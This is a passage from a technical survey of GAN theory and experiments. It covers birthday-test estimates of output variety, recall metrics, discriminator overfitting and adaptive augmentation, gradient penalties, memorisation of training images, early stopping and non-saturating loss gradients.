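Arora and Zhang used CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs, to test three GANs with discriminators of similar size. The first was DCGAN, a convolutional network trained with the original GAN loss. The second, MIX+DCGAN, was a mixture of three such networks. The third was ALI, which trains an extra network alongside the generator.

At least half of the batches of 400 faces from DCGAN and MIX+DCGAN contained a duplicate, which implies a support of about 160,000 by the squaring rule or 115,000 by the more exact formula. At 640 faces, 90% of batches contained a duplicate, which implies about 89,000, so the two batch sizes give roughly similar estimates. A generator that sampled the CelebA photographs at random would need batches of about 530 to produce duplicates half of the time, so these GANs were less varied than their training set. They were not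 simply copying it, since the duplicates differed from the nearest training photographs. ALI needed batches of about 1,000 to produce duplicates half of the time, which implies a support of a million images by the squaring rule, five times the size of the training set.

Arora and Zhang considered even a million distinct faces too few, because people know thousands of others and hardly ever meet a double. But they did not run the test on real photographs. Doing so would have shown how often a viewer accepts two real pictures as duplicates.

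The test fails on blurry images, so for CIFAR-10 they chose Stacked GAN, then the best generator for that dataset, and tested each class separately.

| Class | Batch size at which duplicates become likely | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 500 | 250,000 |
| Dog | 300 | 90,000 |
| Horse | 200 | 40,000 |
| Cat, truck | 100 | 10,000 |
| Car, frog | 50 | 2,500 |

Each class has 5,000 training images, so only cars and frogs fall below the size of the training set. At least for cars, the cause is uneven probability, because the generator produced one particular car very often.

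Bedroom photographs gave no usable estimate of support size. The most similar pairs from a DCGAN were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, and such images made up 43 of 900 samples. The most similar clean pairs did not look alike. If a viewer counted the corrupted images as duplicates, duplicates would appear in half of all batches of 35, which implies a support size of about 1,200. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what the viewer counts as a duplicate.

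*High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaced the viewer with FaceNet, a network that detects whether two pictures show the same person. It reports a support of about 60,000, three times its training set of 20,000. This figure is not comparable with the others because CelebA contains only about 11,000 people, so FaceNet would find the same person twice in half of all batches of about 120 real CelebA photographs.

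The variety of a GAN's outputs can also be tested without looking for duplicates. *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?* (Aiylam, Alam and Wang, 2018), lecture notes from an MIT course, describes experiments by Santurkar, Schmidt and Mądry, who trained classifiers on labelled photographs and used them to label generated ones. Several GANs produced the categories in very unequal proportions, while ALI came close to equal ones. Hundreds of thousands of generated images were also no more useful than a few hundred real ones for training a new classifier. This result suggests less variety than the birthday test does, but it is also affected by flaws in image quality.

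### Does the size of the discriminator explain the numbers?

By Corollary 3.2, a list of roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ images can fool a discriminator with $p$ parameters, so Arora and Zhang looked for a link between $p$ and variety. They trained DCGANs on faces with eight discriminator widths, from 16 to 128 channels in the first layer, and kept everything else fixed. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width. The support estimate rose nearly in proportion to the number of parameters and then levelled off, perhaps because the depth stayed the same. Arora and Zhang called this a crude first test and said that more extensive experiments were needed.

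The direction of the trend fits the theorem, but the size of the support does not. *DCGAN Tutorial* (Inkawhich, 2018) lists the layers of the standard discriminator, which has 64 channels in its first layer and parameters that add up to 2.77 million. With the same layout, the eight widths run from about 175,000 to 11 million parameters. At ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, the theorem guarantees that a list of 277 million images can fool the standard discriminator. The measured support of 160,000 is about 1,700 times smaller. The formula gives 160,000 images only when ε ≈ 4.2, but the largest possible gap is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that size.

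A shortage of parameters does not force such a small support either. With the spike construction described earlier, a fully connected network with 2.77 million parameters could recognise a list of 160,000 images, though a convolutional discriminator may not be able to do the same. The measured lack of variety is much greater than Corollary 3.2 accounts for, and training is the more likely cause. Larger discriminators could have increased variety by giving the generator better gradients, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the one in the theorem.

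### Mixtures of generators

Arora and colleagues derived a training method, MIX+GAN, from their equilibrium theorems. It trains up to five generators and five discriminators together, a limit set by GPU memory. Each network has a weight, which for a generator is the probability that the next sample comes from it. The objective is the weighted average of the ordinary GAN objective over all pairs of generator and discriminator, and training updates the weights along with the networks. Some networks tended to lose nearly all their weight, so Arora and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the weights from becoming too unequal.

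They judged the result by the Inception Score, which depends on the labels that an image classifier assigns. If $p(y|x)$ is the classifier's distribution over labels for image $x$, and $p(y)$ is the average over all generated images, the score is

$$\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big)$$

The Inception score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary from image to image. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five DCGANs scored 7.72, a single DCGAN scored 7.16, and real images scored 11.24. A single DCGAN with about as many parameters as the mixture, tuned over 27 settings, scored only 7.34, so the gain does not come from size alone. For Wasserstein GANs, the mixture raised the score from 3.82 to 4.04.

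The mixture showed no gain in the birthday test. Three generators with separate supports of equal size should triple the support, which would raise the batch size at which duplicates appear from about 400 to about 690, but MIX+DCGAN also produced duplicates at about 400. This is compatible with the Inception Score result because that score cannot detect a small support. A generator with one convincing picture per class would score well. The comparison is also loose because the mixture had five components on CIFAR-10 and three on CelebA. Both numbers are far smaller than the order of $p/\varepsilon^2$ generators in the equilibrium theorem.

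### Adding an encoder leaves the loophole open

ALI did better than DCGAN in the birthday test, plausibly because of its encoder-decoder design, which is nearly identical to BiGAN's. Encoder-decoder GANs add a network $E$, the encoder, that maps an image to a noise vector. The discriminator then judges pairs, either a real image with its code, $(x, E(x))$, or a generated image with the noise that produced it, $(G(z), z)$. With an unlimited discriminator, the two kinds of pair become indistinguishable only if the generator matches the data distribution and the encoder inverts the generator. The discriminator might detect a generator that produces few distinct images, because many unrelated noise vectors would lead to the same image.

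Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017), in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, proved that a discriminator of limited size does not enforce this. They assume that real images contain a little noise. In a 64×64 colour image with a code of 100 numbers, for instance, every 122nd of the 12,288 pixel values is a random Gaussian number, too few for a viewer to notice. The bad solution then works as follows:

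- The encoder copies out those 100 noisy values and returns them as the code. It needs only 100 weights, and the code carries no information about what the picture shows.
- The generator stores $m$ real images and divides the space of noise vectors into $m$ regions of equal probability, one for each image. Given $z$, it outputs the image for the region that contains $z$, with the numbers of $z$ written into the noisy positions.

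In both kinds of pair, the code is now exactly the noise inside the image, so the pairs differ only in that the generated images come from a stored list. For a fixed discriminator, the average over generated pairs is a mean of $m$ independent terms, one per stored image, so it is close to the average over real pairs. The net argument of Theorem 3.1 extends this to all discriminators at once, and a list of order $p/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, is again enough.

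The hard part was finding an encoder smaller than the discriminator, which makes the test fairer because the discriminator can then compute the encoder. Nobody can write down a small network that extracts meaningful codes from photographs, and the noise trick avoids the need for one. Like Corollary 3.2, the theorem shows only that a bad solution exists. ALI's higher variety in the birthday test may come from how it trains, which the theorem does not address.

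### From duplicates to recall

Later work on large GANs mostly reports recall, in the version that Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, defined. It takes 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images and converts each into features with a pretrained classifier. Around each generated feature vector $f_j$ it draws a ball $B_j$ that reaches to the third-nearest other generated one. Recall is the share of real images $r_i$ that fall inside at least one ball:

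$$\text{recall}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\Big[r_i\in\bigcup_j B_j\Big]$$

Precision swaps the roles of the two sets and measures how realistic the generated images are.

Precision and recall measure separately what the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual score for image generators, combines into one number. FID fits one Gaussian to the features of real images and another to those of generated images, then measures the distance between the two. BigGAN, a large GAN trained on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, had good FID for lemons and broccoli but very low recall, so it missed much of the variation in those classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also removed a layer from StyleGAN's discriminator that measures how much the images in a batch differ. Precision rose and recall fell, which suggests that letting the discriminator judge a whole batch helps variety.

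Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured recall for their own model, R3GAN, in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) gives values for larger ImageNet images. The last column includes flow models, which, like diffusion models, generate images in many small steps.

| Dataset | Earlier GANs | R3GAN | Diffusion and flow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN-XL 0.47 | 0.57 | |
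| FFHQ faces, 256×256 | StyleGAN2 0.43 | 0.49 | |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | BigGAN-deep 0.48 | 0.59 | about 0.63 |
| ImageNet, 256×256 | BigGAN-deep 0.28, StyleGAN-XL 0.53 | | DiT-XL/2 0.57, SiT-XL/2 0.59 |

The best GANs are only a few hundredths behind diffusion models in recall. BigGAN-deep has a recall of 0.28 and the highest precision in its comparison, 0.87. Truncation, which means sampling only typical noise vectors to get better pictures, also produces high precision with low recall. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports a further improvement, an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256×256 in a single step, but FID alone does not show how much of the improvement is in variety.

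### What changed between DCGAN and R3GAN

Discriminators have grown since 2017, but size does not explain these differences. On CIFAR-10, R3GAN has higher recall than StyleGAN-XL, although its generator and discriminator together have 40 million parameters and StyleGAN-XL's discriminator alone has 125 million. StyleGAN-XL's discriminator starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

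Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common combinations of handwritten digits, where a classifier can count how many combinations a generator produces. They trained the same small networks with two losses, each with penalties on the discriminator's slope at real and generated images. The generator produced 693 combinations with the original GAN loss and all 1,000 with a loss called relativistic pairing.

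In the original loss, a generated image only has to fall on the real side of the boundary between real and generated images, so all the outputs can cluster just past it. The relativistic loss scores each generated image against a real one, so there is in effect a boundary near every real image. Sun and colleagues had shown that this objective has no local minima at solutions that drop modes, although gradient descent does not always converge without the penalties. Since the architecture stayed fixed, the loss, not limited capacity, caused the 307 missing combinations.

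With its final architecture, R3GAN also found all 1,000 modes. In the same comparison, DCGAN found 99, a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty found 959 and StyleGAN2 found 940. But finding all 1,000 modes is less demanding than the birthday test, because a generator that could produce only 1,000 images, one per combination, would still find them all.

### How far to trust recall

Recall doesn't replace the birthday test either. Suppose a generator only reproduces images from a fixed random sample of 160,000 real photographs. If we drew 50,000 images from it, about 43,000 would be different, and they would be spread over the data much as fresh photographs would be, so its recall would be close to that of a perfect generator. The rise in recall therefore shows that newer GANs cover more kinds of image, but it doesn't show whether their support has grown.

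Recall can also be too high even on its own terms, because one generated image can cover many real ones. *CADMA* (2026) tested this on a mixture of seven Gaussians by gradually moving the generated points from six of them into the seventh, so that the correct score falls from 1 to 1/7. Recall was off by 0.21 on average, and by 0.25 in a similar test on CIFAR-10. *CADMA* instead pairs each real image with at most one nearby generated image and counts the pairs, which reduced the average errors to 0.02 and 0.04. Errors of 0.2 are several times the gap in recall between R3GAN and diffusion models. However, the tests distort the data far more than a good generator does, and errors that affect both kinds of model equally would not change their ranking.

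*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) measures variety with scores that need no comparison with real images. One of them, the RKE score, is $1/\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')^2]$ for two independent samples $X$ and $X'$, where the similarity $k$ is 1 for identical images and falls as the images become less alike. If $k$ were 1 for duplicates and 0 for all other pairs, this would be exactly the effective number that the birthday test estimates. On every dataset tested, real test images scored clearly higher than the output of pretrained generators. So the shortage of variety is not unique to adversarial training, and discriminator capacity cannot be its only cause.

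Farnia and colleagues trace part of the gap in variety to finite training sets, which on average have less variety than the population. That can explain little of the gap on ImageNet. Their comparisons use at most 20,000 samples, and a generator that drew at random from the 1.3 million training images would produce only about 150 repeats in 20,000 draws.

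## When the discriminator is too large for the data

Corollary 3.2 concerns discriminators that are too small to detect a lack of variety in generated images, but a discriminator can also be too large for its training set. The spike construction described earlier needs about half a million parameters to recognise all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and modern discriminators have tens of millions. Such a network can learn which images are in the training set without learning much about what real images have in common, which is called discriminator overfitting.

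### How memorisation spoils the training signal

A discriminator that has memorised its training set gives high outputs on those images and low outputs on everything else, including other real photographs. The generator learns only from the discriminator's slope at the generated images. If the output is low everywhere except at the training images, that slope no longer shows which changes would make a generated image more realistic.

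Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, tested BigGAN's discriminator for memorisation by counting how many real ImageNet photographs it labelled real. It labelled more than 98% of training images real, but between 50% and 55% of validation images, which it had not seen. Such a gap is unsurprising given the sample requirement of Theorem 3.1. BigGAN's discriminator has 88 million parameters at 128×128 pixels, so $p/\varepsilon^2$ at ε = 0.1 is 8.8 billion images, and ImageNet has 1.3 million.

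Brock and colleagues are too harsh in calling the validation accuracy no better than random guessing, because the test contained only real images. The discriminator's loss approached zero during training, which suggests that it rejected nearly all generated images. A network that accepts half of the unseen photographs and almost no generated ones can still tell the two apart to some extent.

Memorisation also weakens the discriminator's training signal. BigGAN's loss for a real image is $\max(0, 1-D(x))$, which has zero gradient once $D(x)$ exceeds 1. When nearly all training images are past that point, only generated images still produce gradients, and these lower the discriminator's outputs. Brock and colleagues suggest that the outputs fall until the discriminator misclassifies many real images at once and receives a sudden large correction. This would explain the regular spikes they saw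 in its weight matrices.

BigGAN still improved the best FID on ImageNet from 18.65 to 7.4, so a discriminator that memorises its training data can be useful when the dataset is large. Its training eventually collapsed, so Brock and colleagues had to use copies of the network saved before the collapse. A smaller discriminator, or one with dropout (which switches off random units during training), gave worse results.

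### Quality at each dataset size

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained StyleGAN2 on random subsets of FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs, at 256×256 pixels. In every run FID fell at first and then rose, and the rise began sooner when there were fewer images. The discriminator's outputs on real and generated images overlapped at first and then drifted apart, and FID began to rise at about the time the overlap disappeared. Outputs on held-out real images moved towards those on generated images, as one would expect if the discriminator were memorising its training images.

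Their remedy, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), randomly distorts every image the discriminator receives, real or generated. The distortions include rotations, shifts, and changes of scale and colour, and each occurs with probability $p$. The next table gives the median FID of three runs at each training-set size. Karras and colleagues always computed FID against the full dataset, even when they trained on a subset.

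| Training images | FID without augmentation | FID with ADA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.2 | 21.3 |
| 5,000 | 49.7 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 30.7 | 8.1 |
| 30,000 | 12.3 | 5.5 |
| 70,000 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 140,000 (with mirror images) | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Training with ADA on 5,000 photographs gave a better score than training without it on 30,000. The benefit disappears when there is plenty of data. On photographs of cats, ADA lowered FID from 15.9 to 10.5 at 30,000 images but raised it from 8.6 to 9.3 at 100,000.

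The right value of $p$ depends on the dataset and changes during training, so ADA adjusts it automatically. Every four batches, it averages the sign of the discriminator's output on the latest 256 training images. An average of 0 means half of the outputs are positive, and an average of 1 means all of them are, which indicates overfitting. ADA raises $p$ when the average is above 0.6 (80% positive outputs) and lowers it otherwise.

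CIFAR-10 is a small dataset by this standard. When the networks also received its class labels, ADA cut FID from 6.96 to 3.49, and further tuning cut it to 2.42.

Karras and colleagues varied the number of channels in every layer of the discriminator from a quarter of the usual number to twice that. Smaller discriminators generally gave worse images and still overfitted. This was true even with a quarter of the channels, which leaves roughly a sixteenth of the parameters.

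### Why the distortions need not appear in the output

If we rotated only the training images, the generator would learn to produce rotated images. ADA distorts the generated images in the same way, so the discriminator compares two distorted distributions. Let $T$ be the operation that turns a distribution of images into the distribution of their distorted versions. Training then aims for

$$T P_G = T P_{\text{real}}$$

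If different distributions always remain different after distortion, this equation has only one solution, $P_G = P_{\text{real}}$, and the distortions do not leak into the output. Karras and colleagues call this property invertibility. It applies to the distribution, not to each image. For example, blacking out a random 90% of images destroys those images, but the original distribution can be recovered from the rest.

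The two-image example shows when invertibility fails. Suppose the distortion swaps A and B with probability α. A generator that outputs A with probability $q$ then shows the discriminator an A with probability

$$\tfrac12 + (1-2\alpha)\big(q-\tfrac12\big)$$

With α = 0.25, the real share of A, 0.8, becomes 0.65, and only a generator with $q = 0.8$ matches it. With α = ½, every generator's share of A becomes ½, so the discriminator can no longer detect an error. Just below ½, the solution is still unique but hard to find. At α = 0.45, for example, distortion reduces the difference between a generator with $q = 0.4$ and the real data from 0.4 to 0.04.

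Random rotation by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° behaves the same way. If every image is rotated this way, all four orientations are equally common and the generator cannot learn which one is upright. If the rotation is applied only with probability $p < 1$, upright images are more common than the rest. In the experiments, the generated images were always upright when $p$ was below about 0.85. At that value, 36% of the distorted real images are upright and 21% have each of the other orientations. Karras and colleagues recommend keeping $p$ below 0.8. A sequence of invertible distortions is itself invertible, so they could check each distortion separately.

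The invertibility argument also holds with the empirical distribution in place of $P_{\text{real}}$, so the ideal optimum on a finite sample is still to reproduce the training set. Augmentation makes that optimum harder to reach, because the discriminator has to recognise every distorted version of a training image to single it out.

Others have tried different ways to keep the discriminator from becoming too confident. *Deceive D* (2021) presents some generated images to the discriminator as real. *Adversarial Semantic Augmentation for Training Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data* (2025) alters the internal features of images instead of their pixels. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) slightly overstates the success of ADA when it reports that overfitting no longer occurred even on small datasets. With 2,000 images, ADA raised the augmentation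 probability $p$ beyond the safe limit, and FID began to get worse once $p$ passed about 0.5.

### Gradient penalties as a limit on the discriminator class

A penalty on the discriminator's slope shrinks the class of functions it can learn. If the slope never exceeds $K$, its outputs at a training image and at an unseen real image a distance $r$ away differ by at most $Kr$. A stronger penalty lowers $K$, which makes it harder for the discriminator to separate the two images.

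High-dimensional images are far apart, however, so a critic with a low $K$ can still memorise the samples. In the earlier Gaussian example with 1,000 dimensions, a 1-Lipschitz critic could give two samples from the same distribution average scores that differ by more than 1.1, although a typical point has length 1. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also stop the critic from detecting real differences between photographs and generated images.

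The experiments are consistent with this. Brock and colleagues used the R1 penalty, which is $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}$ times the discriminator's average squared slope at the real images. At the standard strength γ = 10, training no longer collapsed, but the Inception Score fell by 45%. At γ = 1 the score still fell by 20%. The discriminator's validation accuracy stayed low whichever form of regularisation they used. When Karras and colleagues trained on 2,000 faces, the gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues gave an FID of 79.2, compared with 78.8 for the baseline and 16.5 for ADA.

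R1 penalises the discriminator's slope only at the training images, so an unrestricted discriminator could place a flat-topped peak on each of them and incur no penalty.

Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, proved that averaging the squared slope uniformly over the whole space does not help either. In three or more dimensions, a discriminator can rise to infinity at every training image while its average squared slope stays finite, because the steep regions have so little volume. The optimal discriminator's score is then infinite for every generated distribution except the training set itself. The result covers simplified versions of several penalties, including that of Gulrajani and colleagues. It does not apply to their original penalty, because that measures the slope on segments that end at training images and so always cross the steep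 regions. If every real image is within distance $R$ of every generated one, the penalised score is at most $R + R^2/(4\lambda)$.

### Do generators copy their training images?

The ideal optimum on a finite sample is the training set, so one might expect GANs trained on little data to reproduce it. In *When do GANs replicate?*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 with their standard procedures on subsets of 200 to 30,000 images of faces, bedrooms and flowers. They drew 1,024 samples from each generator and counted a sample as a copy if its nearest training image was within a fixed distance in pixel space. This criterion is strict, since a slightly shifted copy would not count.

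On the smallest subsets the generators produced almost exact copies, and the share of copies fell as the subsets grew. Feng and colleagues fitted this share with an exponential decay in the subset's intrinsic dimension, and the decay rates were similar for both networks and all three kinds of image. Because they model dataset size as an exponential function of intrinsic dimension, their formulas imply a power-law decay in dataset size, although they describe it as exponential. Each doubling of the dataset therefore cuts the share of copies by a constant factor, which is much slower than exponential decay.

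People rating the images on a five-point scale usually gave high scores for the smallest training sets, where the generators were copying the training images. Scores then fell and rose again as the training sets grew. StyleGAN2 was an exception on faces and flowers, where it produced poor images from the smallest sets.

Too little data does not always lead to copying. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) used artificial data with 1,024 dimensions and found that training on smaller sets produced samples further from the training examples. Karras and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They calculated the FID of a hypothetical generator that replays its training set, and with 1,000 faces it was about the same as ADA's 21.3. StyleGAN2 without augmentation scored 100.2, far worse than copying would. The likely explanation is that a memorising discriminator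 can stop giving useful gradients long before the generator reaches the training images. Because ADA scored about the same as copying, FID cannot show whether its generator had learned to make new faces or had memorised the 1,000 old ones.

Copies also turn up in GANs trained on all of CIFAR-10. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) drew a million images from each of several pretrained GANs and diffusion models and searched for near-copies of training images. They found more than 120 from StyleGAN2 with ADA and more than 120 from a standard diffusion model. They concluded that diffusion models reveal more of their training data than GANs do, but the StyleGAN2 result shows that augmentation does not rule out copying, as expected from the argument about invertibility.

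Carlini and colleagues could not search by pixel distance alone, because a plain image, such as a bird against a clear sky, is close to many others. *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025) describes their criterion, which divides the distance from a generated image to its closest training image by the average distance to its nearest training images. This ratio is low for a copy, which is much closer to one training image than to the others. With this method they identified 1,280 memorised images in the output of 16 diffusion models, about 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The memorised images were almost the same from model to model, so the memorisation seems to come more from the dataset than from any one network.

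To reduce copying directly, *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) proposes discarding, during training, generated samples that nearly duplicate a training image.

### Stopping before memorisation

Yang and E explain how a GAN can approach the true distribution even though its final destination is the training set. They replace the generator with a probability density $p_t$ on the unit cube, which training can change freely at every point. The discriminator is a weighted sum of ReLU neurons whose inner weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the coefficients of the sum. A penalty on the squared size of the coefficients gives a unique optimal discriminator. If the discriminator is always optimal, the density follows

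$$\frac{dp_t}{dt} = k * (P_{\text{real}} - P_t)$$

Here $k*$ stands for a smoothing operation determined by the neurons. The density grows wherever the smoothed real distribution exceeds the smoothed generated one.

Now compare training on the population with training on $m$ examples. The two runs start from the same density and receive slightly different updates. The smoothing averages over many examples, so the updates differ by at most $s_m$, which is of order $\sqrt{\log d/m}$. After time $t$ the two densities are at most $s_m t$ apart. Meanwhile, the run on the population approaches the real density with an error of at most $N/\sqrt t$, where $N$ measures how rough the difference between the real density and the starting density is. Together,

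$$W(P_{\text{real}},P_t) \le \sqrt d\,\Big(\frac{N}{\sqrt t} + s_m t\Big)$$

(Yang and E prove this for the order-2 Wasserstein distance, which is never smaller than $W$.)

The first term falls with time and the second grows, so the best time to stop is proportional to $m^{1/3}$, which gives an error of order $m^{-1/6}$ in any dimension. Halving this error takes 64 times as much data, far less than it takes to halve the error of the raw training set when $d = 20$. If training continues forever, the generated distribution converges to the training set. Yang and E also analysed a discriminator that learns at the same speed as the density, with a weaker penalty on its outputs, and found a similar result with an error of order $m^{-1/8}$.

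The reason is that training corrects broad differences between the distributions quickly and fine ones slowly, and the difference between a smooth population and a set of isolated points consists mostly of fine detail. Yang and E also proved that if the generator is already perfect and the data are uniform, a critic of this kind needs more than order $m^{1-2/d}$ time to approach the optimal 1-Lipschitz critic for the sample. That optimal critic would pull the generator towards the training examples. For $d = 20$ the bound is of order $m^{0.9}$, so it grows almost in proportion to the size of the dataset.

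Favero and Sclocchi (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found a similar law in diffusion models for images and text. The models generalised first and began to memorise after a time proportional to the size of the dataset. Favero and Sclocchi recommend a stopping time that scales in the same way.

For image GANs, Yang and E's bound is too large to be informative. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $m = 50{,}000$, and ignoring constants, it is about 13 times $N^{2/3}$, while two random points in the cube are only about 23 apart. If the images lie on a lower-dimensional surface, they have no density and $N$ is infinite. The analysis also leaves out the generator network. Yang and E argue that the generator's gradients on the sample and on the population should also differ by order $1/\sqrt m$, but they have no proof that the rest of the argument carries over, because the loss is not convex in the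 generator.

Stopping early is not enough when data are very scarce. Karras and colleagues report the best FID from each training run, so their scores already include the benefit of stopping early, yet training on 1,000 faces without augmentation still gave an FID of 100.2.

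## What the generator follows when the discriminator is not optimal

Standard algorithms stop training the discriminator far short of the inner maximum, which it must reach for the generator to be minimising a distance. For the original GAN they have to stop early, because an optimal discriminator would give the generator almost no useful gradient.

### Why a perfect discriminator stops the original GAN

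A generator that turns 100 random numbers into an image can only produce images on surfaces of at most 100 dimensions, in a space with thousands of dimensions. Photographs probably also lie near a surface of low dimension. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* shows that two such surfaces almost never coincide over a whole region. They may cross, as two curves in a plane do, but the probability of an image lying exactly on the crossing is zero. There is therefore a discriminator that outputs 1 on practically all real images and 0 on practically all generated ones, and is flat around nearly every one of them. Where it is flat, the generator cannot learn from it which changes would make an image more realistic.

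A nearly perfect discriminator also gives the generator little gradient. Suppose $D$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of a perfect discriminator in both value and slope. The original generator loss for an image is $\log(1-D)$. The size of its slope is that of $D$ divided by $1-D$, which is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. If $M$ bounds the average rate at which the outputs change with the generator's parameters, the generator's gradient is smaller than $M\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$.

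To measure the effect on a DCGAN, Arjovsky and Bottou froze its generator after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data and trained a new discriminator against each version. The new discriminator reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images looked good. Within 4,000 steps the generator's gradient had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude. The training signal weakened as the discriminator's estimate of the JS divergence improved.

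### The loss that implementations use

In practice the generator usually maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. This is the non-saturating loss. A discriminator computes its probability from an unrestricted number, the logit $a$, through $D = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. Under either loss, the generator moves each image in the direction in which the logit rises fastest, but with a different strength:

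$$\text{original: } D\,\nabla a \qquad\qquad \text{non-saturating: } (1-D)\,\nabla a$$

For an image with $D = 0.001$, the gradient of the original loss with respect to the image is 0.001 times the size of the logit's gradient, while the gradient of the non-saturating loss is 0.999 times its size.

The logit of the optimal discriminator is $\log(P_{\text{real}}/P_G)$. Suppose the real and generated data are one-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centres 10 apart. The logit then has slope 10 everywhere, and $D$ at the centre of the generated distribution is about 2 × 10⁻²². For a sample at that centre, the gradient of the original loss has magnitude about 2 × 10⁻²¹, while the gradient of the non-saturating loss has magnitude 10.

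Changing the loss also changes the distance. We can write $-\log D$ as $\log\frac{1-D}{D} - \log(1-D)$, and for the optimal discriminator $(1-D^*)/D^*$ equals $P_G/P_{\text{real}}$. From this, Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the generator's gradient is that of

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_G\|P_{\text{real}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JS}(P_{\text{real}},P_G)$$

The whole expression equals $2\,\mathrm{KL}(M\|P_{\text{real}})$, where $M$ is the even mixture of the two distributions. This is zero only when $P_G = P_{\text{real}}$, so they were wrong to think that the minus sign pushes the two distributions apart. Even if all three premises held, a GAN with the non-saturating loss would descend this divergence rather than the JS divergence.

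The new divergence is much larger for some errors than for others. If the real data consist of two equally likely images and the generator outputs only one of them, the divergence is 0.26. If the generator gives any probability to an image that never occurs in the data, the divergence is infinite. Arjovsky and Bottou took this to explain why GANs produce good-looking samples but miss part of the variety in the data. However, the divergence is also infinite whenever the two distributions lie on separate surfaces, so it cannot explain how training makes progress in that case.

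They also found that the non-saturating gradient grows and becomes noisier as the discriminator trains, and that the resulting updates make the samples worse. The factor $1-D$ in this gradient never exceeds 1, so a very large gradient means that the logit has become very steep.

### Learning where the divergence gives no direction

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a thought experiment with two parallel line segments, in which the JS divergence stays at log 2 until the segments meet. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) ran this experiment in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* and found that, with the non-saturating loss, the generated line moved onto the real one.

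They then repeated the test in more dimensions. The data lay on a random line in a $d$-dimensional space, the generator was a linear map, and the discriminator was a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Because both distributions were Gaussian, they could calculate how far the fitted distribution was from the true one, and they averaged over 1,000 runs per setting. The non-saturating GAN found the line, though its fit could worsen as the dimension grew. It did worse with 100 discriminator steps per generator step than with 1, 5 or 10, whereas more steps should help if GANs minimise a distance between distributions.

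Adding a gradient penalty to the non-saturating GAN improved its fit and made it less sensitive to the number of discriminator steps. Fedus and colleagues tried 27 settings for each model on images of coloured digits, CelebA and CIFAR-10. The penalties again made training more robust and raised the best Inception Scores. The penalised models performed about as well as a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty while using one discriminator step per generator step instead of five. The Wasserstein GAN still scored best on the digits and CIFAR-10 when measured with a separately trained critic.

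The penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues thus works even without the Wasserstein distance, probably because it limits the slope of the logit, which scales the generator's update under any loss. Stanczuk and colleagues add that in a large comparison by Lucic and colleagues, the original GAN could match the Wasserstein GAN with the right hyperparameters.

The loss cannot fully explain the parallel lines, because a flat logit gives no gradient under any loss. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Generalized Implementation of Wasserstein Distance in GANs* that the value of an unrestricted optimal discriminator at each point depends only on the two densities there, so its slope is uninformative when the distributions do not overlap. The useful slope has to come from the discriminator network and how it is trained.

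### Architecture and training time as the discriminator class

*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that the objective does not determine the discriminator away from the sample points. Many functions with different slopes are therefore equally good, and gradient ascent on a network selects one of them.

The neural tangent kernel describes the selection. For a discriminator $D_v$ with parameters $v$, it is

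$$k(x,y) = \nabla_v D_v(x)\cdot\nabla_v D_v(y)$$

and it measures how much a small training step on the example $y$ changes the output at $x$. In the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, the kernel stays constant during training, so it depends only on the architecture and on how the weights are initialised.

Take a critic with no Lipschitz constraint that starts as the function $f_0$, and train it for a time $t$ to widen the gap in average score. It becomes $f_t = f_0 + t f^*$, with

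$$f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat P_{\text{real}}}[k(y,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat P_G}[k(y,x)]$$

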